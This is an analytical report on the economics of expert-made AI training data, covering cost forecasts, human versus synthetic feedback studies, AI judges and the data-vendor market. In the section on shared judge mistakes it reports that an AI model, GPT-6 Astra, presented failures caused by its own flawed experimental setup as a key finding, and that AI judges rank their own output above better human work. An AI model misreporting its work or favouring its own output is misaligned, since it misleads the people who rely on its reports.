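Zhu and Kang also give two examples. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used 140,000 training items. At an assumed $100 per item, the data would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 items, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. These data costs are what the items would have cost if people had made each one to order. Nobody paid them, and Zhu and Kang point out that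 MiniMax could have taken its items from another model.

The examples are more useful as a check on Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks. Computing cost about $3.60 per item for MiniMax and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL, compared with Mechanize's figure of $480 per run. At $3.60, a lab wastes almost nothing by training on a poor task, so the argument applies only where attempts are long, as in complex software or office work.

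### The case for $100 billion a year

DePue expects labs to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, up from about $7 billion now. That requires growth of

(100 ÷ 7)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 94 percent a year

for four years. He supports it by saying that a more than tenfold increase is reasonable, but tenfold would be $70 billion, and $100 billion takes fourteenfold.

DePue starts from the observation that models improve predictably when developers increase both model size and the amount of data. The internet supplied that data almost for free, but it contains only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and labs are also running out of hard practice problems. Much of the knowledge models still lack was never online, such as how a particular company handles an insurance claim. Labs will have to license such knowledge from its owners or pay experts to write it down. He thinks that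 as computing budgets reach trillions of dollars, labs will treat data as being as important as computing power and spend hundreds of billions on it.

He adds that the last pieces of data can be the most valuable. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 50-step job without an error 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9 percent, it does so 95 percent of the time. A lab could justify paying a great deal for a dataset that makes this small improvement, because it may turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that can do the job alone.

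Dwarkesh Patel supports the premise that models need enormous amounts of data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making models bigger won't close the gap, because under a well-known scaling law even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data for the same result. Such inefficient learning can still be worthwhile for a lab, since it uses each new skill in billions of sessions. But most of the training tokens are ordinary web text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many hours of expert work a model needs.

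The money for DePue's forecast could exist. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. If OpenAI's $440 billion for training starts in 2026 and grows steadily after 2027, it reaches about $146 billion in 2030, or 4.6 times the 2026 figure. Data spending would have to grow three times as much as that. The formula shows what this takes if all labs' training budgets grow like OpenAI's and computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to experts:

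| *s* | Data spending in 2030, starting from $7B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $101B |
| 1 | $32B |
| 1.5 | $10B |

DePue's figure is therefore consistent with OpenAI's plans if data and computing are strong complements, with *s* around 0.5. The fall in data's share since 2025 suggests a higher *s*, which would mean a smaller total. His figure also includes licenses for existing archives, so experts would receive only part of it.

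Readers of DePue's essay also objected that companies that know their data is valuable may refuse to sell it, and that models that learn on the job, inside a customer's own systems, would let labs do without much of that data. DePue regards progress in learning from less data as slow and unpredictable, and argues that better learning can't supply information nobody has recorded.

### The case that less data would be enough

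Greenblatt thinks that AI progress would slow by less than 25 percent if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on having experts make or label individual pieces of data. That cap would be a 90 percent cut for a lab that now spends $1 billion a year.

One reason he gives is that labs spend much more on researchers and experiments than on data. He also argues that much of the progress people credit to data comes from research into producing it, such as finding a better way to filter web pages, and his cap wouldn't affect that research. He adds that AI is especially good at speeding up the production of training data, and that most labeling takes decent judgment more than knowledge the model lacks. (The next section covers how well models can do this judging.) Finally, he argues that skills transfer between fields. Greenblatt says that Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring large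 numbers of mathematicians and security specialists to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

The same formula shows how much this depends on *s*. Here is how far a 90 percent cut in data would slow progress if everything else stayed the same and data made up 5 or 10 percent of the research budget:

| *s* | Data is 5% of the budget | Data is 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% slower | 47% slower |
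| 1 | 11% slower | 21% slower |
| 2 | 7% slower | 13% slower |

Greenblatt's estimate fits the current budget shares if *s* is 1 or higher, but not if *s* is 0.5, the value at which DePue's forecast holds. The estimate and the forecast can't both be right unless *s* falls or data becomes more important to training than it is now.

DePue and Greenblatt disagree most directly about transfer. DePue attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to concentrated efforts to collect data in those fields. But he includes custom tasks, environments and dedicated research teams in those efforts, and Greenblatt would count much of that as research. The little evidence from the market is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other skills, which counts against Greenblatt's view. Poor transfer would also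 give labs a reason to keep buying data for one profession after another.

Chinese labs come close to a test of the cap. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, or about $83 million each, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Huxiu puts China's whole budget for high-end training data lower, at 1 to 2 billion yuan ($150 million to $300 million), probably because it counts different purchases. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones.

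This seems to support Greenblatt, but Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from how quickly open models catch up. He argues that they catch up because data drives progress and is easy to copy. A lab can train on the answers of a competitor's model and so benefit from expert work that the competitor paid for. If he is right, a lab that follows others can manage on $83 million a year, but the leaders could not all cut their spending to that level without slowing down. Copying would also make expert data less profitable for the lab that buys it, since the buyer's advantage might last only a few months.

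## Whether AI feedback replaces experts or raises demand for them

A lab can replace some expert work in four ways: training on a competitor's answers, having a model judge answers, having a model write examples and tasks, or having a program check results. Each method replaces a different part of the accountant's work on the house sale. Whether the lab needs more or fewer of her hours depends on the work that remains.

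### Four ways to need fewer experts

A lab can use a model as a judge by giving it the question, two replies and some instructions, then recording its choice instead of the accountant's. The model can also grade replies against a rubric the accountant wrote earlier. This removes nearly all of the accountant's comparing and grading, but someone still has to decide what a good answer contains and find out how often the model is wrong.

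A model can also write the training material. A lab might have it generate 1,000 fictional people who have sold a house, with a question and a reply for each, or folders of deeds and invoices. This saves an accountant most of the writing, but the accountant still has to check that the cases are realistic and the answers correct, and to add cases that the model misses.

Programs can check results that are either right or wrong, such as the amount in one field of a tax return. Once the program exists, nobody needs to read the model's attempts. But before an engineer can write it, an accountant has to establish how the tax rules apply, for example that repainting a hall doesn't reduce the taxable gain. No program can check whether a letter to a worried client strikes the right tone.

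The last method, training one model on a stronger one's answers, is called distillation. The developer then needs few experts of its own, but distillation also copies the stronger model's mistakes, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A lab can also distill its own large models into small ones, so that the same expert work serves several products. But the lab with the best model in a field has no stronger model to copy, so it still has to pay experts for anything new.

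### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons of human and synthetic data use equal numbers of examples, which hides the difference in cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead spent the same amount on each. They trained three small open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to answer questions helpfully and summarize forum posts.

The human preference data came from existing collections: HelpSteer3, SHP (which infers preferences from Reddit votes), and Anthropic's HH for helpfulness, and OpenAI's TL;DR for summaries. For the synthetic data, a small model played both the user and the assistant and wrote two candidate replies. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in random order, and the majority result determined which reply was preferred.

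A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, nearly all of it for the 32 judgments. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what crowd workers had cost in an earlier project. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

Each trained model then responded to 2,048 test prompts, and a third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared every response with a reference. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won.

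On helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the budget rose to $1,000. HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

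On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama reached 72 percent with synthetic data and 59 percent with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarize before any training, and human data at first made it worse:

| Spent on human data | Pairs | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | 33% |
| $200 | 153 | 23% |
| $300 | 230 | 20% |
| $400 | 307 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 769 | 28% |
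| $3,900 | 3,000 | 31% |
| $7,800 | 6,000 | 42% |
| $10,400 | 8,000 | 45% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 52% |
| $15,600 | 12,000 | 53% |

With a few hundred dollars of synthetic data, Qwen scored above 53 percent. When Banerjee and colleagues spent 95 to 99 percent of $13,000 on human summaries and the rest on synthetic ones, Llama scored 52 to 56 percent, less than with either source alone. Every model trained on the Reddit votes answered questions worse than it did without training, so data from humans isn't always good.

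These results are weak evidence about accountants. The human data came from crowd workers and forum users, on tasks that most adults can do, and the models were far smaller than those frontier labs train. The final judge was also a model and may share other models' biases. To check this, two members of the team judged 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time and with the judge 72 and 76 percent of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time and with the judge 78 and 66 percent. With only 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points, so the judge could be as reliable as a person or clearly worse.

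The cost difference between human and AI feedback is even larger when the humans are experts. If a specialist needs ten minutes to compare two answers and costs the lab $135 an hour, one comparison costs $22.50 and 10,000 cost $225,000. Few labs would pay that for ordinary questions if a model's choices were nearly as good, so comparing ordinary answers will probably be the first kind of expert work to disappear. Banerjee and colleagues recommend starting with synthetic data and paying people only where their data can improve the model after synthetic data stops helping.

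### Models against crowd workers

Models are already better value than people for simple labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, then trained small classifiers on the labels. The crowd workers' 3,800 training labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labeled almost 26,000 comments for $28.

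Three of the four classifiers did better with the model's labels. One improved from 0.726 to 0.771 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The fourth dropped slightly, from 0.740 to 0.718. With 3,800 labels from each source, the results were about equal, so the model's main advantage was that the researchers could afford more of its labels.

The wording of the task also affected the labels. When GPT-5.2 was asked a single question, it marked 30 percent of the comments as hostile. When it was asked first whether the comment concerned immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, it marked 22 percent, the same share as in the human test labels. The researchers had introduced the two questions because people couldn't agree on the answer to one.

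People also labeled the 1,200 comments that Hakimi and colleagues used to test the classifiers. Three or six people judged each comment, for a total of 4,350 judgments, more than the 3,800 in the training set. Replacing every human training label would therefore have removed slightly less than half of the human work.

Labels from people with experience are worth more when the task gets harder. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, collected labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews from four sources. The easier task was to name each topic and whether the reviewer liked it, and the harder one was to mark the exact words as well. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of a Llama model trained on each set:

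| Source of the labels | Topic and opinion | Exact words as well |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3, a Google model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The expert's lead over Gemma grows from 1.5 points to more than 5. But the "expert" was a PhD student with practice in this kind of labeling, who mostly approved existing labels. Two experts also wrote the test answers under similar guidelines, which probably favored the expert's labels. The result supports paying for care and experience more than for professional knowledge.

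Models aren't always much cheaper than crowd workers. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per sentence. Donhauser and colleagues put the cost of a model running on their own hardware at no more than $0.0025 per sentence, but estimated $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the most expensive models at the time.

A lab can use both AI and human feedback. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one model label everything and a second model estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. People then reviewed only the labels with the highest estimates. This cut the cost of human labeling by up to 90 percent, and on most datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2 percent of those trained on human labels alone. The experiments used models from 2024, so the savings could be larger now.

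A system that sends people only a model's low-confidence cases would miss the model's high-confidence mistakes. In the TikTok study, classifiers using GPT-5.2's labels had more than 90 percent confidence in 11 to 30 percent of their mistakes, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers using human labels.

### Rubrics in medicine and finance

Models have a less clear advantage in experiments with professionals. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 patient encounters, to grade notes an AI system wrote from recordings of the visits. OpenAI's o3 model wrote rubrics for the same cases at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

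The researchers then compared how different rubrics ranked the same ten notes. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For later versions of the system, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and the model's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rankings agree on 71 percent of pairs. So the model didn't agree very well with the clinicians, but it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

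For the four earlier versions, however, two clinicians agreed with each other more than with the model. Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to better model rubrics and partly to better notes. The median score had risen from 84 to 95 percent, so the ten notes were often too similar to rank reliably, which made the clinicians' agreement with each other easy to match. The company that makes the system led the study. The model's rubrics covered only whether a note reflected the visit accurately, not whether the treatment was right.

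The same study shows how AI judges can make a clinician's time more valuable. A model applied the clinicians' rubrics more than 216,000 times with no clinician present. A rubric qualified only if the model using it favored the same note as the rubric's author. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 47 percent did not pass this test. Writing criteria that a model applies as intended seems to be a skill in itself.

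For health questions, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics still fall short of human-written ones, but improve when the model first sees rubrics that people wrote for similar questions. Old expert work can therefore replace some new expert work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Health-SCORE, a project that reuses expert work on a larger scale by sorting expert-written criteria into a general library and picking the relevant ones for each new question. Such collections can be large. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. A lab with a collection like this needs physicians mainly for questions that the collection doesn't cover.

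In finance, how well AI reproduces experts' criteria depends heavily on the benchmark. The system in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reproduced 81 percent of the experts' criteria, including the expected value, on one benchmark, 61 percent on a second and 41 percent on a third. The experts who wrote the third had listed many facts that the question didn't ask for. Their choices may have been arbitrary, but a good analyst also knows what a client needs to hear without having to ask, and a lab would want to buy that knowledge.

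The survey also describes a test for stock market listings in which a model drafts and refines the rubrics, and experts do the final review. Most professional rubrics will probably be made this way in the near future.

There seems to be no comparable experiment in law. The legal rubrics of Akyürek and colleagues have separate criteria for stating the law correctly and for applying it correctly to the client's facts. A model that can look up statutes should be able to write the first kind of criterion more easily than the second.

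### Mistakes that judges share

The most serious problem with AI judges is that they favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found the more capable ones no less biased toward their own answers, and sometimes more. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models ranked their own output above better human work. A lab that let such a model choose its training examples would throw out some of the best ones.

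A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of these tests. Astra capped their output length so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that also overlooked the effect of this cap would accept that finding.

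Using another company's model as the judge helps, but models from different companies can make the same errors. Lin and colleagues found that a different model was usually better at finding errors than the one that had made them. However, Hakimi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 both called comments about border control hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the setup.

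A judge can't recognize a fact it has never encountered. If a company always settles one kind of insurance claim in an unusual way, and nobody has written this down outside the company, a model can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Search tools solve this problem for new laws and published prices but not for private knowledge. Giving the model examples doesn't always solve it either. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart where the human designer made a simple one.

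Other questions have no correct answer. The crowd workers in the TikTok study often disagreed about where criticism of immigration policy becomes hostility to immigrants. An outside expert agreed with the majority of them on 88 percent of a sample of comments, and on 96 percent of the sampled comments where the workers were unanimous. A model might learn to predict the majority's opinion quite well, but opinions change, so a company that says its rules reflect what the public or the medical profession thinks has to keep asking them. For these questions, it needs a representative group more than a highly qualified one.

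Finally, someone has to measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a lab believes that its judge is right 90 percent of the time and wants to know this to within three percentage points. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 384

answers that experts have graded. At half an hour each and $135 an hour, they cost about $26,000. The number is the same whether the judge grades 10,000 answers or 10 million.

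So this work is necessary, but there isn't much of it. A lab that checked its judges in 100 specialties for four new models a year would need about 77,000 expert hours. Five such labs would need 384,000, roughly what Mercor's contractors worked in a week and a half in July 2026. Building new tests adds some demand. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks, in fields from chip design to law, made with 14 specialized data companies. Even at 100 hours per task, making them would take less than a tenth of the hours Mercor buys in a week. Testing alone can't support a market of the present size, so most of the demand has to come from training.

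### When models know more than the experts

All these reasons for keeping people weaken as models improve. In October 2026, the best models met 65 percent of Epoch's criteria on average, and a month later Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. Hong and colleagues point out that a 65 percent score is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. But they removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The need for human work can therefore stay high for a long time and then drop quickly.

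Once a model is more accurate than the expert, her corrections can make the data worse. Suppose the model answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, the expert answers 85 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18.5 percent of questions, and the model is right in 77 percent of those cases. If the lab always used her answer, accuracy would fall from 95 to 85 percent. She would be useful only if she could tell which disagreements came from the model's mistakes. Qwen's early decline on summaries may be a case of human data damaging an existing skill, although other explanations are possible.

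Models may also improve in a field without any new experts from it, as Greenblatt argues. The clinical notes may be an example. Their median score rose from 83 to 95 percent when Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system, switched to newer general-purpose models. But the labs that built those models may have paid physicians to train them, so expert feedback could have caused the increase.

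If models overtake ordinary professionals, labs will still want feedback from the few people who can find the remaining mistakes. Labs could also replace expert opinions with outcomes, such as whether the tax authority accepted the return or the patient recovered. Outcomes can reveal errors that no expert would notice, but they often take months to arrive, and a patient may recover despite bad advice.

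### More hours or fewer

A simple formula shows when a rise in productivity puts experts out of work. Let *g* be how many times as much useful feedback an expert produces per hour with AI's help. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If hourly pay and the payout share stay the same, the price of an item falls to 1/*g* of what it was, and the lab buys *g*^*e* times as many. Each item takes 1/*g* of the time, so total hours change by a factor of

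*g*^*e* ÷ *g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)

The house-sale rubric took an expert four hours, three to write and one to review. If a model writes the rubric and the expert only reviews it, *g* is 4. Total expert hours then double if *e* is 1.5 and halve if *e* is 0.5.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 2 | 0.71 times | No change | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| *g* = 4 | 0.50 times | No change | 2 times | 4 times |
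| *g* = 10 | 0.32 times | No change | 3.2 times | 10 times |

A *g* of 4 is optimistic for rubrics today. If the accountant still has to write every criterion the model misses, and this takes a proportional share of the three hours, a rubric takes 1.6 to 2.8 hours at the match rates in *FinAutoRubric*. That puts *g* between 1.4 and 2.5, or higher if some of the missing criteria are unnecessary.

The formula also assumes that the vendor passes on the whole saving. In the original example, the lab pays $500 per item and the vendor keeps $180 of it. If the accountants' time falls from four hours to one but the vendor still keeps $180, the price falls only to $260. With an *e* of 1.5, the lab then buys 2.7 times as many items, and total hours fall by a third instead of doubling. Total hours would grow only if *e* were above 2.1.

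AI can also make experts less productive, as it did for the linguist who struggled to finish a single rubric. If finding a question that the model gets wrong takes twice as long, *g* is 0.5 and the effects are reversed, so hours rise by 41 percent if *e* is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent if it is 1.5. Better models can therefore increase expert hours for a while when buyers hardly respond to price, because each useful item takes more work.

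Nobody has measured *e* for expert feedback. One estimate follows from the elasticity of substitution between data and computing, *s*. If a lab's total budget is fixed and data's share of it is *b*, then

*e* = *s* × (1 − *b*) + *b*

If data makes up 10 percent of the budget, *e* is 0.55 when *s* is 0.5 and 1.45 when *s* is 1.5. Data's share of spending has fallen recently, which is weak evidence that *s* is at least 1. If it is, *e* is also at least 1.

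The vendors' growth seems to show that AI increases the demand for experts. Mercor spends more on running models than on its employees' salaries, yet the contractor hours it buys each week doubled in the nine months to July 2026. But much of this AI recruits and supervises people, which doesn't necessarily help them write rubrics faster. Demand was also growing for other reasons, such as larger computing budgets and customers leaving Scale AI. If these would have multiplied demand by *A* at an unchanged price, hours change by a factor of

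*A* × *g*^(*e* − 1)

Suppose that *g* was 2 over those nine months. A doubling of hours then fits very different values of *e*:

| Growth in demand from other causes (*A*) | *e* that fits |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Twofold | 1.0 |
| Threefold | 0.4 |

OpenAI's computing budget grew about threefold in a year, equivalent to 2.3-fold over nine months, so a value somewhat below 1 is at least as plausible as one above 1. Rising revenue shows that AI hasn't yet replaced experts overall, but the growth may have causes other than AI.

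A price cut with nothing else changing would be a better test. Mercor's pay cut for the video taggers came close, but outsiders don't know whether Meta paid less or ordered more as a result.

*e* probably also differs by type of work. A lab that needs 384 graded answers to check a judge won't buy more if the price falls, so *e* is near zero and a fourfold rise in productivity would cut those hours by three quarters. Labs are unlikely to buy many comparisons of ordinary answers at any price an expert would accept, because models make them for a cent or two. *e* is most likely to exceed 1 for tasks and rubrics in professions that models still handle badly. At $500 an item, a lab might cover only accountants and general lawyers, while at $200 it might add insurance adjusters, customs brokers and dozens of other occupations.

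## Who buys and how stable their orders are

Whether a vendor needs experts such as insurance adjusters or customs brokers depends on orders from a few companies. Makers of foundation models paid Mercor roughly $559 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of its revenue. According to The Information, Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The other big vendors don't publish such a breakdown, but they sell largely to the same labs.

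### What one departure would cost

Mercor hasn't published any single customer's share. If five labs split the 91 percent equally, each accounts for 18 percent of revenue. If three do, each accounts for 30 percent, and if one lab buys as much as all the other labs together, it accounts for about 45 percent. The table applies these shares to June 2026, when Mercor billed $167 million. The last two columns show how long the remaining customers would take to replace the revenue from a lost lab, first at Mercor's growth rate in the first half of 2026 and then at the slower rate it forecast for the second half.

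| Departing customer's share | Monthly billings afterward | Run rate afterward | Recovery at 17.5% growth a month | Recovery at 5.8% growth a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | $137M | $1.6B | 1.2 months | 3.5 months |
| 30% | $117M | $1.4B | 2.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 45% | $92M | $1.1B | 3.7 months | 10.7 months |

Fast growth therefore hides the risk of losing a customer. Growth from a vendor's other customers can replace the lost revenue in two months during a boom, but takes half a year in a calmer market. If the other customers aren't growing at all, the revenue isn't replaced.

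A vendor's profits are less stable than its sales. Suppose a vendor bills $100 million a month, pays contractors $67 million and spends $30 million on staff, software and offices, leaving a $3 million profit. If a customer worth 30 percent of sales leaves, payments to contractors fall by $20 million, but the $30 million in other spending stays the same for a while, so the vendor loses about $7 million a month. Losing just 9 percent of sales would eliminate its profit. Contractors lose the most when a customer leaves, since two thirds of the lost revenue would have gone to them.

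### Scale AI after Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Google, which was Scale's largest customer, and OpenAI then planned to move their work elsewhere because they feared that Scale could expose their research priorities to Meta, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, a summary of a Reuters report. A competitor that sees a lab's order for 1,000 rubrics on tax law can infer what the lab's next model is supposed to be good at. Buteau concludes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

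Mercor's run rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that some of the increase came from Scale's former customers. Even if all of it did, the $350 million would equal only 40 percent of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. Other vendors, including Surge AI, also gained customers, so Scale may have lost more than that. Scale's reported revenue forecast of $2 billion for 2025 suggests a smaller loss, but nobody outside the company knows how much of that revenue was expected from Meta or from software.

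Part of the growth that vendors reported in 2025 came from labs moving orders between vendors. When a lab moves an order from Scale to Mercor, Mercor's revenue rises but total spending stays the same. An investor who projected the whole market from Mercor's growth in the summer of 2025 would have counted orders that Scale had lost as new demand.

### Meta's pause with Mercor

Less than a year later, Mercor lost work from Meta after a data breach. In March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and used it to attack many companies. On March 30 a group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed a breach to Fortune, which named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. By April 4 Meta had suspended its projects with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated,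 according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Meta halted work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI kept its projects going. Some contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*, so they lost income immediately. Meta still hadn't resumed work in late July, according to Zhidongxi's summary of Mercor's finances.

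Yet Mercor grew faster after the breach than before it. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Mercor's run rate had recently reached $1 billion when the breach happened, and it reached $2 billion in June. If monthly billings rose smoothly from $63 million in December to $83 million in March, and then to $167 million in June, the half-year total would be $632 million. That is within 3 percent of the actual $614 million, and much closer than the total implied by steady growth from December to June.

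Meta may not have been a very large customer. Its best-known project at Mercor was the video tagging, which about 5,000 people worked on. If they worked 20 hours a week at $16 an hour and received two thirds of what Meta paid, the project brought in about $10 million a month, an eighth of Mercor's billings in March. The hours are a guess, Meta had other projects, and this one may have ended before the breach. At the growth rates that followed, other customers could replace that $10 million a month within weeks.

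The episode doesn't show that Mercor could survive losing OpenAI or Anthropic as easily, because both chose to stay despite having the same reason to leave as Meta. Kannegieter points out that the stolen data was allegedly for sale at $1 million, less than Mercor paid its contractors in a single day. A breach at a vendor shared by several labs could therefore give competitors years of expert work almost for free, and cause several customers to leave in the same week.

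### Work inside the labs

A lab that worries about leaks can hire experts itself. OpenAI has led an effort to recruit former investment bankers to train its models, according to Kannegieter. Chinese companies do this openly. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) per task. Tasks can take hours, and a three-hour task would pay $5 to $25 an hour. The platforms also keep broad rights to reuse the work.

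Another motive for hiring experts directly is to save the vendor's share. An expert who earns $90 an hour costs a lab $135 through a vendor. Suppose the lab can recruit and pay the expert itself for $105 an hour, plus $10 million a year for a permanent team. It saves $30 an hour, so it breaks even at about 333,000 hours a year, which would cost $45 million through a vendor. If Mercor's margin rises to the 56 percent it forecasts for 2030, the same hour would cost $205 and the lab would break even at about 100,000 hours a year. The possibility that labs will hire directly limits how much vendors can charge.

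A lab that spends $1 billion a year is far above either threshold, so it must have other reasons for using vendors. The main one is probably flexibility. A lab may want 1,000 accountants for six weeks and then none, and a vendor can move some of them to another customer. In-house teams also have drawbacks. Sean Cai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a blog post for data companies, that a separate human data team makes it harder for researchers to communicate with vendors. He thinks this is a large part of why many labs leave data budgets to the researchers.

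Labs can also take over only part of the work. According to Cai, some build their own environments and ask vendors only for tasks, graders or records of how experts reason. Vendors then lose the revenue from building software, but the experts work as many hours as before. A fall in vendors' revenue is therefore weak evidence that labs need fewer experts. If labs moved a fifth of an estimated $7 billion in vendor spending in-house and kept the same experts at the same pay, vendors would lose $1.4 billion in revenue while the experts' earnings stayed the same.

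### How labs place orders

Researchers often have only a rough idea of what data they need. Cai describes their purchases as small experiments in which talented people get a budget to explore a direction, and a vendor can persuade them that a certain kind of data would help. Preferences differ between labs and between teams in the same lab. A vendor can win a large order through a good relationship with one researcher and lose it when that researcher changes projects.

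Most orders are short. If a typical project lasts three months, a vendor has to replace a third of its billings every month to stay the same size. TechCrunch called Mercor's 2025 run rate "annualized recurring revenue", a term from software subscriptions, but a lab can stop after any batch. Ifeng reports that hundreds of people were writing prompts and rubrics on the Mercor project that ended within days of the former content marketer's arrival. Short projects raise hourly prices because vendors have to recruit for each one and people want extra pay for unreliable work. They also make a run rate a poor forecast of the next year's revenue.

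Prices fall when labs use several vendors. Labs compare suppliers in trials, and Cai complains that data companies' engineers spend too much time on these trials and too little on checking quality. Once a lab has approved several suppliers, it can shift work between them quickly. Handshake's AI business could hardly have grown about a hundredfold in a year if labs couldn't do this. Labs could also cut Handshake's orders just as fast.

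Exclusive contracts raise the price of each item, while shared datasets spread the cost over several buyers. Cai writes that Anthropic pushes for exclusivity when it finds a new type of environment but otherwise prefers to buy raw data. Revenue from a shared dataset can grow without more expert work, because the same data is sold again. That revenue can also stop suddenly, because each lab needs to buy the dataset only once.

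Changes in the type of data are the hardest to foresee. In January 2026, according to Cai, labs were investing most in automating finance, health care and law. What they buy in any field is room for improvement. Since training works only on tasks that a model sometimes solves, the range of useful tasks moves with every new model. Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve most of the coding tasks that contractors wrote, so Cai expected labs to want recordings of real programmers at work instead. (Opus 4.5 is itself several versions out of date.)

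A new type of data is expensive at first because few vendors can make it, and the price falls when others learn how. Sales of one type may boom and collapse within a year while total spending rises. The labs tend to change direction together because they compete on the same skills, so a vendor with five customers that all want legal rubrics could see all five cut their orders at once.

Even a single buyer's spending on one product is hard to predict. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (January 2026) calls Anthropic the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use. It estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and would spend three to five times as much in 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million, a fivefold increase would bring the total to $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion it had reportedly discussed spending. The estimates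 may cover different products, but they suggest that the company didn't spend the full amount.

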